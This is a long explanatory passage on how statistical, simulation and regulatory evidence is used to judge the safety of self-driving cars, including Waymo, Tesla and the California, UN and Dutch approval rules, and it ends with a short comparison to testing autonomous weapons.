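Assessors tend either to reuse all of an old record or to discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises both habits, because the first can produce overconfident claims and the second wastes expensive evidence.

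Zhao and colleagues offer a middle way. They extend conservative Bayesian inference to two unknown failure rates, one for the old version and one for the new. The assessor specifies the design goal, the prior confidence in the old version, and a probability, φ, that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same method works for an old and a new city.

Take the earlier example, in which an assessor is 90% confident that a car meets a goal of one-hundredth of the human death rate. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the human rate at 95% confidence. The company now installs a new version and is 99% sure that it is no worse. In the least favourable case, there are three possibilities:

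| Possibility | Before any driving | After 69 million miles by the old version | After 19 million more by the new one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both versions just meet the goal | 89% | 93.9% | 95.0% |
| Both are about as deadly as human drivers | 10% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| The old one was almost perfect and the new one is as deadly as human drivers | 1% | 1.1% | 0.9% |

The old version's miles halve the probability in the second row, because a car with the human death rate would have had a 47% chance of driving that far without a death. They cannot reduce the probability in the third row, because an almost perfect old version would have had a clean record however bad the new version is. Confidence in the new version is 93.9%, and the new version would have to drive about 19 million miles without a death to raise it to 95%. If the old version had driven about 93 million miles without a death,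 the new version would not need to drive any miles to reach 95%.

The result is very sensitive to φ. If the company is only 80% sure that the new version is no worse, the third row starts at 20% and the new version needs more than 170 million miles. The old version needed only 69 million from scratch because it started with 90% confidence that it met the goal, and the new version has no such confidence of its own. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, the new version would need at least about 160 million miles however long the old version's record was.

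So an assessor should ask what justifies the 99% figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulated testing before release and libraries of regression tests, which check that a new version still handles situations that earlier versions handled. Such a library can only contain situations that somebody has recorded or imagined. The developer's release history also provides evidence, but it is weak. If none of the last 50 releases made the cars more dangerous, then by the rule of three, the chance that the next one will could still be as high as 6%. Supporting 99% this way would take about 300 harmless releases.

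Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply a similar method to a car that has driven through a winter without failure and now faces summer in the same city, with unchanged software. In their example, difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. A thousand failure-free winter situations then provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. A company moving from a dry city to a snowy one would find it hard to defend the assumption that the new conditions are no worse, so its old record would provide little evidence under this method.

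### Expanding a fleet on its own record

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how much further a fleet can drive before the chance of a mishap becomes unacceptable, an amount of driving they call the confidence horizon. This is a more modest question than whether the car meets a very low failure rate.

The assessor supplies the prior probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. If this is 92%, and the operator wants 95% confidence of no mishap, the fleet can go on to drive five times the distance it has already covered without one. A fleet of constant size that has run safely for two months can therefore run for another ten. A growing fleet covers the permitted distance sooner. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, a year of safe operation supports about 17 more months, and a sudden rise in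 production shortens that period further.

For cars on public roads, where nobody would expect a fault-free system, Bishop and colleagues use an approximation that holds only for early trials. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is no more than one in 100 million km, and wants 90% confidence that further driving will be free of mishaps. The assessor can have that confidence for up to three times as much driving as the cars have already done. The company could run one test car for a month, three for the next month and nine for the third, a total of 13 car-months. That would support another 39 car-months, or a little over four months with nine cars.

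Aviation has similarly built confidence in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that flight tests before certification cannot support confidence in an aircraft type over its whole life. The tests may support confidence in a small fleet for its first six months, and the aircraft's service in those months can then support confidence in a larger fleet for the next six.

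Philip Koopman objects to gaining confidence this way, because removing the driver to find out whether a car is safe without one endangers passers-by if it isn't. In a presentation to San Francisco's transportation authority three weeks after the Cruise crash, Koopman (2023) listed harm from unfinished software among the burdens already falling on the public, and said the benefits would come only once the cars were safe. He argued that there should be no deaths for several years, and that regulators should be able to audit what companies report.

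The case for staged deployment is that a small fleet can do only limited harm before its operator finds out. Even if a fleet were ten times as deadly as human drivers, its first million miles would average about 0.1 deaths. No company can obtain lifetime evidence in advance, so requiring it would mean never starting. This is a reasonable reply, but the method needs considerable confidence before the first driverless mile. To be 95% confident that the car will drive the same distance again without a mishap, the assessor must have begun with 82% confidence that it had no dangerous fault. For a hundred times that distance, the assessor must have begun with about 95% confidence, so the driving adds almost nothing. Koopman's objection therefore still applies to any company that can't explain where its initial confidence came from.

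Bishop and colleagues also accept that a single mishap would erase the confidence gained. Their calculation assumes that the software and conditions stay the same, or that the developer can show convincingly that any changes have not made the car less safe. The calculation suits the first months of a robotaxi service much better than a fleet of Waymo's present size.

### Miles with a person at the wheel

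Much of the initial confidence comes from supervised driving. In 2020 Schwall and colleagues at Waymo published an unusually detailed estimate of how often the company's operators had prevented a collision. Waymo's cars had driven 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel, and 65,000 driverless miles by the end of September 2020. Schwall and colleagues counted every contact between a car and anything else, including a pedestrian who walked into the side of a stationary car.

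There were 20 actual contacts, one of them in driverless operation. In another 27 cases, an operator took over and a simulation predicted a contact if the software had kept driving. By this count, operators prevented 27 of 47 contacts, or 57%. The 62% figure counts 29 of the 47 as simulated by including two actual contacts that would have been more severe without the operator. Operators made a larger difference to the serious cases, since five of the seven supervised events severe enough to set off an airbag were simulated.

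Waymo uses what it calls counterfactual simulation to work out what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. Engineers start with the car's position, speed and sensor recordings from the moment of the takeover and let the same software version drive the simulated car for a few seconds. They check whether the simulated car overlaps with anyone else's recorded path. An overlap does not prove there would have been a crash, because other people would have reacted to the car's different behavior.

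Suppose a Waymo starts braking for a pedestrian who does not intend to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind has no reason to slow down. When engineers simulate the Waymo continuing to brake without the takeover, the recorded car behind appears to drive into it. To avoid such false crashes, they replace the other driver's recorded movement with a model of how people brake and swerve. If there is still contact, they estimate its severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

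They used the software that had been running at the time because the latest version had already been improved using lessons from these same takeovers. Testing the latest version on them would have overstated its performance.

The weakest part of the simulation is its model of other people. It gives one fixed response to each situation, while a real driver might be looking away, so the simulation could show a crash that would not have happened or a near miss that would have been a crash. In one of the five simulated airbag cases, a driver was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane at night. The simulated Waymo stopped but was hit, because the engineers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. The 57% is therefore an estimate produced with Waymo's own models. It describes operators with good driving records whom the company trained and monitored for drowsiness,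 so it can't be applied to another company's test drivers, let alone ordinary car owners.

### Why disengagements are a poor measure

A disengagement occurs when control passes from the driving system to a human. California publishes companies' reports of disengagements, which are far more frequent than crashes, so analysts have been tempted to treat a falling rate as a sign of growing safety.

Most disengagements have little to do with danger. In Waymo's simulations, more than 99.9% of them led to no contact, so the 29 simulated contacts came from at least 29,000 disengagements. Some drivers take over because they are nervous or the ride is uncomfortable. When a driver misses a real danger and is lucky, no disengagement is recorded. Companies can also lower the rate by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, so the rate can fall while testing becomes more dangerous.

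Zhao and colleagues add that the driver's behavior changes along with the software. If a system makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver fails to catch one mistake in 1,000, there is a crash every million miles. If the developer then improves the system until it makes such a mistake only every 10,000 miles, the driver may come to trust it, pay less attention and miss one mistake in 50. Disengagements would then fall by about 90%, but there would be a crash every 500,000 miles, twice as often as before.

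A long decline in disengagements shows that the software has improved on average, but the next release might be worse, and a forecast based on earlier releases would not detect this until failures appeared. Zhao and colleagues still find disengagement trends useful for planning road tests. A forecast might also serve as a prior in a safety argument if the developer first removed the irrelevant disengagements, added the missed dangers and checked that past forecasts had been accurate at high levels of confidence.

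### The death in Tempe

Supervision failed in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian or predict where she was going. The operator, who was supposed to catch such mistakes, had been looking at a phone.

In *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*, Koopman argues that most discussion of the crash missed the point. The vehicle was a test platform, not a self-driving car, and everyone expected its software to have defects because the test was meant to find them. Any case for allowing it on a public road rested on the operator, who had to take full responsibility for safety and be able to intervene in time.

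Brad Templeton accepts in *Safety Drivers for Robocars* that supervised testing puts the public at risk. He asks how much risk is tolerable, and compares the testing to letting learners drive under an adult's supervision. Waymo's 27 avoided contacts suggest that a well-run programme can keep the risk low. But an adult beside a learner expects mistakes every few minutes, while an operator may watch a good driving system for days without having to intervene. A developer that relies on supervised testing should therefore be able to show that its operators stay attentive, for example with records of where they look and how quickly they respond.

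### What Tesla's supervised miles can show

Tesla's customers had driven 18 billion supervised miles by November 2026. At the death rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about 196 deaths over that distance, so it is long enough to measure even the rate of fatal crashes for the system and its drivers together. These miles do not show what would happen if the drivers stopped watching.

Tesla claims that drivers using the system have one-ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company, disputes this figure. If the figure is right and Tesla's drivers prevent eight out of every nine major collisions that the software would otherwise have, the software alone is as dangerous as a human driver. If they prevent a larger share, it is more dangerous. The mileage doesn't show what share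 they prevent. To find out, Tesla would have to analyse its customers' takeovers as Waymo did, which would be harder because the customers are not trained operators.

Motorhead reports that crashes in which an airbag deployed while Tesla's driver assistance was in use rose 186% on city roads, to 414, and 160% on highways, to 536, between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Mileage also grew fast, so these increases do not show that the system became more dangerous. Customers drove 4.25 billion miles in all of 2025 and about 8 billion between May and November 2026. The share of miles driven on city streets, where driving is harder, also rose from 36% to 42% in a year.

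Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors aboard. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, counts nine reported crashes in roughly 500,000 supervised miles between July and November 2025 and compares this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. The comparison is unfair to Tesla, because people would not have reported all nine crashes to the police. If they would have reported 22%, the share IIHS found for other companies, Tesla would have had about two such crashes, or one every 250,000 miles, close to the human rate in IIHS's study. Tesla's share may be higher under the June 2025 reporting rules.

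Evidence from Tesla's driverless cars began to accumulate in 2026. On an earnings call in July, Tesla's head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). If "notable" covers every injury crash, the confidence bound is 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, more than twice Waymo's human benchmark for Austin (3.25). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported one million miles in September. If there were no injury crashes in those miles, the bound would fall to 3.0, just below the benchmark.

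The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, has no pedals or steering wheel in service, so customers' miles in other Tesla models are less direct evidence about it. The Turkish technology site Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports eight Cybercab crashes in the two months after the car's launch in Austin. Four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h. The two crashes with reported injuries happened in tests at higher speeds with a driver aboard. Without separate mileage for the driverless service and the tests, nobody can calculate either crash rate. The driverless cars were also probably doing easier driving, so the lack of reported injuries in their crashes doesn't show that they were safer.

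Tesla announced 10 million miles in December, but Kothari could not establish whether all of them were unsupervised. At the Austin benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 33 injury crashes over that distance. If all the miles were unsupervised, that is enough for a useful comparison, which outsiders could make if Tesla published its driverless miles by city and identified the crashes during those miles.

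### Remote assistance

A remote worker responding to a query from a driverless car might confirm that a lane is closed or identify a vehicle ahead. With most services, the worker advises and the software keeps driving. Tesla also lets remote staff drive the car.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin while a remote operator was driving. Both cars had a safety monitor at the wheel and no passengers. In July 2025 a remote operator took over, accelerated, and drove over a kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Motorhead counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports. These counts cover only crashes, so they do not show how often remote staff help cars on ordinary trips.

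Cummings argues that no company operates a real self-driving car, because all such cars need substantial help from remote staff. In her view, "all self-driving is human-assisted driving", so any claim that AI drives better than people is false. Waymo replies that its staff provide information when the car requests it and do not drive the car remotely.

Cummings is right that the published crash rates cover the software and its remote staff together. In Austin, a Waymo passed a school bus after a remote worker in Michigan gave it a wrong answer, and in the Atlanta floods an agent had to reverse a car out of the water. But her conclusion goes too far. A remote worker answering a question has no time to brake for a driver who runs a red light, so this kind of help can hardly explain why Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Remote help matters much more where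 the car can stop and wait, as at a flooded road or a work zone.

An assessor therefore needs to know how often cars ask for help per mile and what share of the answers are wrong. If cars asked once every 100 miles and staff were wrong once in 1,000 answers, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would receive 40 wrong answers a week. The assessor also needs the number of cars per remote worker, because a company that doubled it would be running a different system from the one that produced its record, even if the software stayed the same.

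## Adding simulation, staged tests and a safety case before release

A developer that releases new driving software every few weeks can't first drive each version for a hundred million miles, so it uses quicker tests before a release: staged encounters on a closed track, libraries of scenarios, recordings of earlier drives, and simulated traffic. These tests can include situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on the road, but each depends on assumptions that developers can check only against road data.

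### Staged and recorded tests

On a closed track, engineers can stage a child running into the street from between two parked vans, using a child-sized dummy on a moving platform. The car, its sensors and the road surface are real, so the test shows whether the car physically stops in time. Engineers can repeat the run at other speeds, in the dark or on a wet surface. But each run takes time to set up, and a dummy on a quiet track is probably easier to detect than a child on a crowded street. The developer also has to trust that its engineers chose the right situations to stage.

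A scenario library is a large collection of driving situations, each with exact positions, speeds and weather, and a rule for deciding whether the car passes. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes scenario-based testing as evaluating vehicles in representative and safety-critical situations rather than only by total mileage.

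A car's crash rate depends on how often it meets the scenarios it fails, as well as on how many it fails. Suppose a car passes 9,900 of 10,000 simulated scenarios and would crash in the other 100. If each of those 100 occurs once in a billion miles of real driving, together they cause a crash every 10 million miles. If each occurs once in a million miles, they cause one every 10,000 miles. The car passes 99% of scenarios in both cases, so the pass rate alone can't show how often it would crash. Engineers also fix the failures they see in testing, so the car's score can improve faster than its safety. An assessor can guard against this by keeping some scenarios secret from them.

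In replay testing, engineers feed sensor data from past drives into new software and check what it detects and decides. The recordings include low sun, dirty lenses and people dressed in ways that no engineer would have thought to simulate. A company with a large archive can test new software on millions of recorded miles without putting a car on the road.

A recording, however, cannot change in response to what the new version does. If the new version brakes a second earlier than the old one did, the rest of the recording shows the street from the wrong position. Replay therefore works well for testing perception and the first moments of a decision. Engineers need a simulation to find out what would have happened next, and Waymo used one to study its operators' takeovers.

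### Simulated traffic

In a full simulation, other drivers and pedestrians respond to the car, so a mistake can develop into a crash as it would on a real street. The developer must model the car, its sensors and other people's behaviour, and an error in any of these affects the results. For example, if simulated pedestrians always looked before stepping off the kerb, almost any car would seem safe around them.

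Hardly anything dangerous happens in realistic simulated traffic, just as in real traffic. A thousand simulated cars running in real time at 25 miles per hour would need about 15 months to cover the 275 million miles in RAND's simplest calculation. To shorten that time, engineers can use more computers or change the traffic so that dangerous encounters happen more often.

### Making danger more frequent

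If engineers simply fill a simulation with reckless drivers, the car will crash far more often than it would on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester makes dangerous situations more common, then gives each result a weight, which *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) calls the likelihood ratio:

weight = (probability of the situation in real traffic) / (probability of the situation in the test)

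In an invented example, other drivers cut in front of a self-driving car. In real traffic, one cut-in in a thousand leaves a dangerously small gap. The tester runs 10,000 simulations, half of them with these tight cut-ins.

| | Ordinary cut-ins | Tight cut-ins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share in real traffic | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Share in the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 1.998 | 0.002 |
| Simulated runs | 5,000 | 5,000 |
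| Crashes | 0 | 100 |

The raw crash rate is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Each crash has a weight of 0.002, so the corrected rate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, or one crash in 50,000 cut-ins. With the natural mix of traffic, the tester would have needed about 5 million cut-ins to see 100 crashes. The test was therefore about 500 times faster and gave a similarly precise answer.

This works only if the tester knows where the danger is. Suppose the car also fails to recognise a certain kind of trailer, and this fault, unknown to the tester, makes it crash in one ordinary cut-in out of 10,000. Its true crash rate is then about one in 8,300, six times the estimate. The 5,000 ordinary runs would contain an average of half a crash from this fault, so there is a 61% chance that the tester sees none and reports one in 50,000. If one such crash occurs, its weight of 1.998 raises the estimate to about one in 4,500.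 The method is right on average over many repetitions, but a single test can be badly wrong in either direction.

The weights also depend on how often tight cut-ins really happen, which the tester must get from road data. If the tester assumes that one cut-in in 1,000 is tight but the real figure is one in 500, the car will crash twice as often on the road as the test predicts, and more simulated runs won't correct the error.

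### Teaching the traffic to find weaknesses

Real driving involves long sequences of decisions by many vehicles, so it is difficult to choose by hand which decisions to make more dangerous. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used a neural network to choose. Their simulated traffic behaves mostly like recorded human traffic, but at certain moments the network raises the probability that a nearby vehicle will do something dangerous, such as cutting in sharply. Weighting the results afterwards corrects for this.

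The network learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. It has trouble learning from whole drives because only a few moments in each affect whether there is a crash, and thousands of others obscure them. Feng and colleagues removed the moments when no crash could follow and trained the network on the rest, joined together. The word "dense" in the method's name refers to this step. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), test vehicles then meet more of the rare events in less time, which makes testing much cheaper.

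The team also tried the method on a real car at two test tracks, one for highway driving and one for urban driving. As the car drove, its software received signals from simulated vehicles around it. This tests the car's movements without risking a real collision, although the car's sensors never have to detect the simulated vehicles.

Feng and colleagues reported that their method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. That would reduce 275 million test miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. They call the acceleration "without loss of unbiasedness", which means that the average result would equal the car's crash rate in their model of normal traffic. This would match the rate on real roads only if the model were accurate.

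Later work has mostly made the tests more efficient. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test environment to the vehicle being tested. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* builds on the same idea by adding a "risk field", a measure of danger around the vehicle that gives the learning system feedback at every moment rather than only in a crash. Predicting a fleet's crash rate before release and later comparing it with the road record would be a stronger test of the whole approach. Waymo's vehicles have now been in enough injury crashes to make that comparison.

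### Checking a simulator against the road

Engineers usually check the parts of a simulator first. They can brake a real car on a wet track and compare its stopping distance with the simulated one. They can rebuild a recorded street in the simulator and see whether the perception software detects the same objects at the same distances in real and simulated images. For traffic, they can compare how often simulated and real drivers cut in, how large a gap they leave and how hard they brake. The real data should come from drives the engineers did not use to build the simulator, or the comparison will make the simulator look too accurate.

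Crashes come from the extremes, so a simulator has to match real driving there as well as on average. Suppose a company has recorded 100,000 cut-ins, and 100 of them were tight. The count of tight cut-ins is uncertain by about 20% in either direction, so any crash rate calculated from it is too, however many simulations the company runs. Rarer situations may have been recorded only two or three times. Simulators are therefore hardest to check on the rare events that developers most need them for.

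Draft UN guidance on automated driving includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. Such a framework can show that a simulator is accurate for the situations it represents, but it can't cover situations the simulator's makers left out.

A simulator can produce situations its makers didn't expect by combining things they modeled, such as a cyclist, a tram and low sun, but it can't include a hazard they never thought of. If a simulation ends when a car first touches a pedestrian, it can't show the car dragging the pedestrian afterwards, as Cruise's robotaxi did. If it models water on the road only as a loss of grip, it can't show the car floating away. The developers of the driving software and its simulator often work for the same company and may overlook the same hazards, so a billion simulated miles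 could all omit the same one.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case has to combine these tests with road evidence. For example, it might claim that a car rarely hits children who run out from between parked vehicles. Suppose the fleet's recordings show that this situation comes up once every 2 million miles, and in simulation the car hits the child once in 1,000 runs. That gives one such collision every 2 billion miles. Track tests support the simulated braking distances. But if real children are harder to detect than simulated ones and the car actually hits one in 50, there would be a collision every 100 million miles, twenty times as often. Reviewers should look hardest at the evidence that the simulated children are realistic.

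The main American standard for such cases is UL 4600, which the standards organisation UL first published in 2020. Koopman led the original drafting. UL 4600 requires the developer to state its claims, connect each one to evidence, and have an independent assessor check the argument. It does not set a test distance or a crash rate. It also has long lists of things a developer might forget, from unusual road users to maintenance mistakes.

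Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, published the structure of its safety case in 2021. The main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: that the vehicle drives proficiently, that it is safe when something breaks, that the company keeps finding and fixing problems, that the vehicle can withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and that the company itself is trustworthy. Road distance is relevant mainly to the claims about proficient driving and about finding and fixing problems. A truck could drive a million miles without a sensor failing, and those miles would provide very little evidence of how it behaves when one does. Publishing the structure lets outsiders see which claims a company thinks it has to prove, but they need the evidence to judge whether it has proved them.

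A safety case can be long and detailed and still be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the case was full of errors and had missed the danger that caused the fire. He also found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That long operating record made them less careful about the rest of the evidence.

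The same could happen with a large mileage total. A company already convinced its cars are safe may look only for evidence that supports its argument, and then pay an assessor who wants to be hired again. A better reviewer looks for ways each claim could be false. For example, if a reviewer at Cruise had asked when a car should not pull over after a collision, the answer might have included when a person is under the car.

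Safety cases also become outdated when the software or the city changes. UL 4600 addresses this with safety performance indicators, measurements that would show a claim to be false. If a case claims that the cars always stop for school buses, a single illegal pass contradicts it, even if nobody is hurt. The developer then has to correct the case as well as the software.

### California's minimum distances

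California is unusual because it requires a minimum test distance. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must first test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. The distances for that application, and for later changes to the permit's operating limits, come from California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*:

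| Vehicle | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Changed operating limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 50,000 miles | 50,000 miles | 25,000 miles |
| Low-speed vehicles | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy trucks | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

The table is for vehicles that will run without a driver. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) confirms that the driverless miles are in addition to those in the first stage, and that low-speed vehicles need 10,000 miles at each stage. At each stage, truck companies can drive up to 400,000 of the required miles outside California if they supply the same reports.

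These distances are far too short to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. If a company drives 50,000 driverless miles without an injury crash, the upper confidence bound on its injury crash rate is 60 per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's average human benchmark. A car that crashed at ten times the benchmark rate would still have a 15% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Waymo's fleet covers 50,000 miles in about two hours. For trucks, a million miles without an injury crash would lower the bound to three per million miles, but a person would be at the wheel for half of those miles.

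The minimum is more useful for catching very bad systems and ensuring that a company has some experience where it plans to operate. The miles must cover the "intended operational design domain", so a company can't do them all on one easy loop. The rules for trucks also require testing in all the conditions in which the system will operate, while the rules for cars don't specify how to divide the distance between, say, dry days and wet nights. The mileage requirement doesn't set a maximum number of crashes. The company submits its federal crash reports, data on hard braking and, depending on the level of automation, records of system failures or stranded vehicles, and the department decides whether it is satisfied.

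The department also requires a description of the safety case, which it may show to outside experts. The case must cover what happens when a part fails, whether the system is safe when everything works as designed, the safety of its AI and operations, and its computer security. To change its operating limits, a company needs the extra miles and an updated safety case, which it can support with road tests or simulation. A company that sells cars to private owners must prevent the automated system from driving on public roads while the car lacks an available update that the company has validated.

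After release, the department can limit a fleet's size, location, speed or operation in bad weather. It imposed one such limit in November 2026, when it banned driverless Waymos from freeways. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to Inside Global Tech.

### Approval without a set distance

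Other governments rely more on judging the developer's argument. In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving systems. One is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals, including Japan and the members of the EU. The other gives countries such as the United States, China and Canada a model for their own rules.

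The first set, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations notified the participating countries that they had six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will take effect then unless more than a fifth of them object. CTV News quotes the secretary of the UN working group as expecting this in January 2027, which fits the official notice, although UN News (2026) had reported that it would take about a month.

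Under the new rules, an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and manufacturers must demonstrate this through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise says that the draft doesn't prescribe a single performance measure. Neither account mentions a minimum road-test distance.

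Without a measured crash rate for attentive drivers, an approval authority has to judge whether the manufacturer has modelled such a driver reasonably and chosen hard enough scenarios. Two authorities could disagree about the same evidence. The monitoring requirement gives them a later check, since manufacturers must keep reporting how their systems perform.

The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles give, as an example of a suitable target, no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to demonstrate this by road testing alone, or 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour. The EU lets manufacturers use other measures and methods, and in practice they have to. UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates, requires manufacturers to check whether an update affects anything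 that an authority has approved.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets no minimum road-test distance. It requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for each authorised vehicle after release, and official inspectors can investigate incidents.

The United States has no federal approval of this kind, so a company doesn't have to prove to NHTSA that a driving system is safe before using it. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and the authorities check afterwards, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. China told the UN working group that its national standard would follow the structure of the global rules and include additional, more detailed provisions, according to All About Industries' *UN Releases Regulations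 for Autonomous Vehicles*.

### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

In April 2026, after more than 18 months of assessment, RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. RDW approved it only as a driver assistance system, so the decision did not establish that the car can drive safely by itself.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* cites data from 1.8 million km (1.1 million miles) driven with the system in Europe, which RDW compared with data from recent Teslas without it. RDW checked how Tesla had collected the data, had its own experts review the statistics, and carried out more than 1,000 test runs over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads. Electrek (2026) gives an earlier total of 1.6 million km and also reports more than 13,000 customer ride-alongs and over 4,500 track scenarios. RDW did not treat Tesla's billions of American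 miles as proof, saying that European cars use different software and that the American version is not comparable.

The European distance was much too short to compare serious crashes. At RAND's American rate, human drivers would have had fewer than one reported injury over 1.8 million km. RDW must therefore have relied mostly on more frequent events, its own tests and Tesla's documents, but it doesn't say in its explanation which events it compared. In April RDW said that the system was "safer than other driver assistance systems" because it monitors the driver so strictly. In its later explanation, RDW more cautiously called the system "at least as safe".

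Outsiders have little chance of checking either version. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla asked to keep the safety file sealed. RDW says it can't always release information because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive material. Commercial sensitivity may be a good reason to withhold source code or designs, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the number of crashes and the definition of a crash.

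After the approval, RDW made Tesla report every month instead of every year. By the time of the explanation, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At the same American rate, human drivers would have had about 11 reported injuries over that distance. Dutch roads are safer than American ones, but some injuries would still be likely, if only because other drivers run into Teslas. Either the cars and their drivers did extremely well, or some injury crashes were not counted as "relevant". RDW would need to define the word before anyone could calculate a crash rate from this record.

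The system changed within seven months. The original version could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and in November RDW approved changes that reduced this to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, the maximum fell from 75 to 55 km/h, which reduces the energy of an impact by nearly half. Test driving could not settle whether a car should be able to drive at 75 km/h on such a street, because the authority had to decide how much risk was acceptable. The cut probably makes the system safer, but it also means the earlier 24 million km came from a version with different speed behaviour.

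RDW's approval could extend to the whole EU if enough member states vote for it. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objected that hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe would then depend on a single national approval (*Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, 2026). The vote may take place on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Before voting, other countries should ask how much of the 1.8 million km was driven in conditions like theirs.

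## Why an equivalent test for autonomous weapons is hard to define

Regulators and car companies argue about how many miles are enough and which crashes to count, but they agree that a crash is a failure and that miles measure exposure. Someone judging an autonomous weapon has to decide what counts as a failure and how to measure exposure before calculating anything.

| Step | Self-driving vehicle | Autonomous weapon |
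| --- | --- | --- |
| Measure exposure | Miles driven | Hours, sorties, engagements or objects examined, each giving a different rate |
| Define a failure | A crash, whoever caused it | An attack that the law or the commander's orders did not allow |
| Find out whether one happened | Sensor logs, police reports, insurance claims | Often impossible after the strike |
| Compare with people | Human crashes per mile | Known mistakes, with no count of correct decisions |
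| Match the test to the use | Drive where the service will run | The next battlefield is unknown, and the opponent can change it |
| Keep the evidence current | Test again after an update | Test again after an update or a new enemy tactic |

### Hours, sorties or engagements

A car is used to cover distance, so its mileage is a fair measure of how many chances it has had to crash. Autonomous weapons have no such natural unit. Suppose that munitions that circle in search of targets make 1,000 flights of two hours each. They examine 5,000 objects on the ground and attack 100, and two of those attacks are wrong. (These numbers are invented, as are others in this section unless a source is named.) That is one wrong attack per 1,000 hours, per 500 flights, per 2,500 objects or per 50 attacks. All four rates are accurate, so a manufacturer could quote the first and a critic the last.

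A rate per attack is also a poor guide to the next place. Suppose a weapon attacks 90% of the enemy vehicles it examines and wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in 1,000:

| | Front line with few civilians | Town behind the lines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enemy vehicles examined | 100 | 5 |
| Civilian vehicles examined | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Correct attacks (average) | 90 | 4.5 |
| Wrong attacks (average) | 1 | 20 |
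| Share of attacks that are wrong | 1% | 82% |

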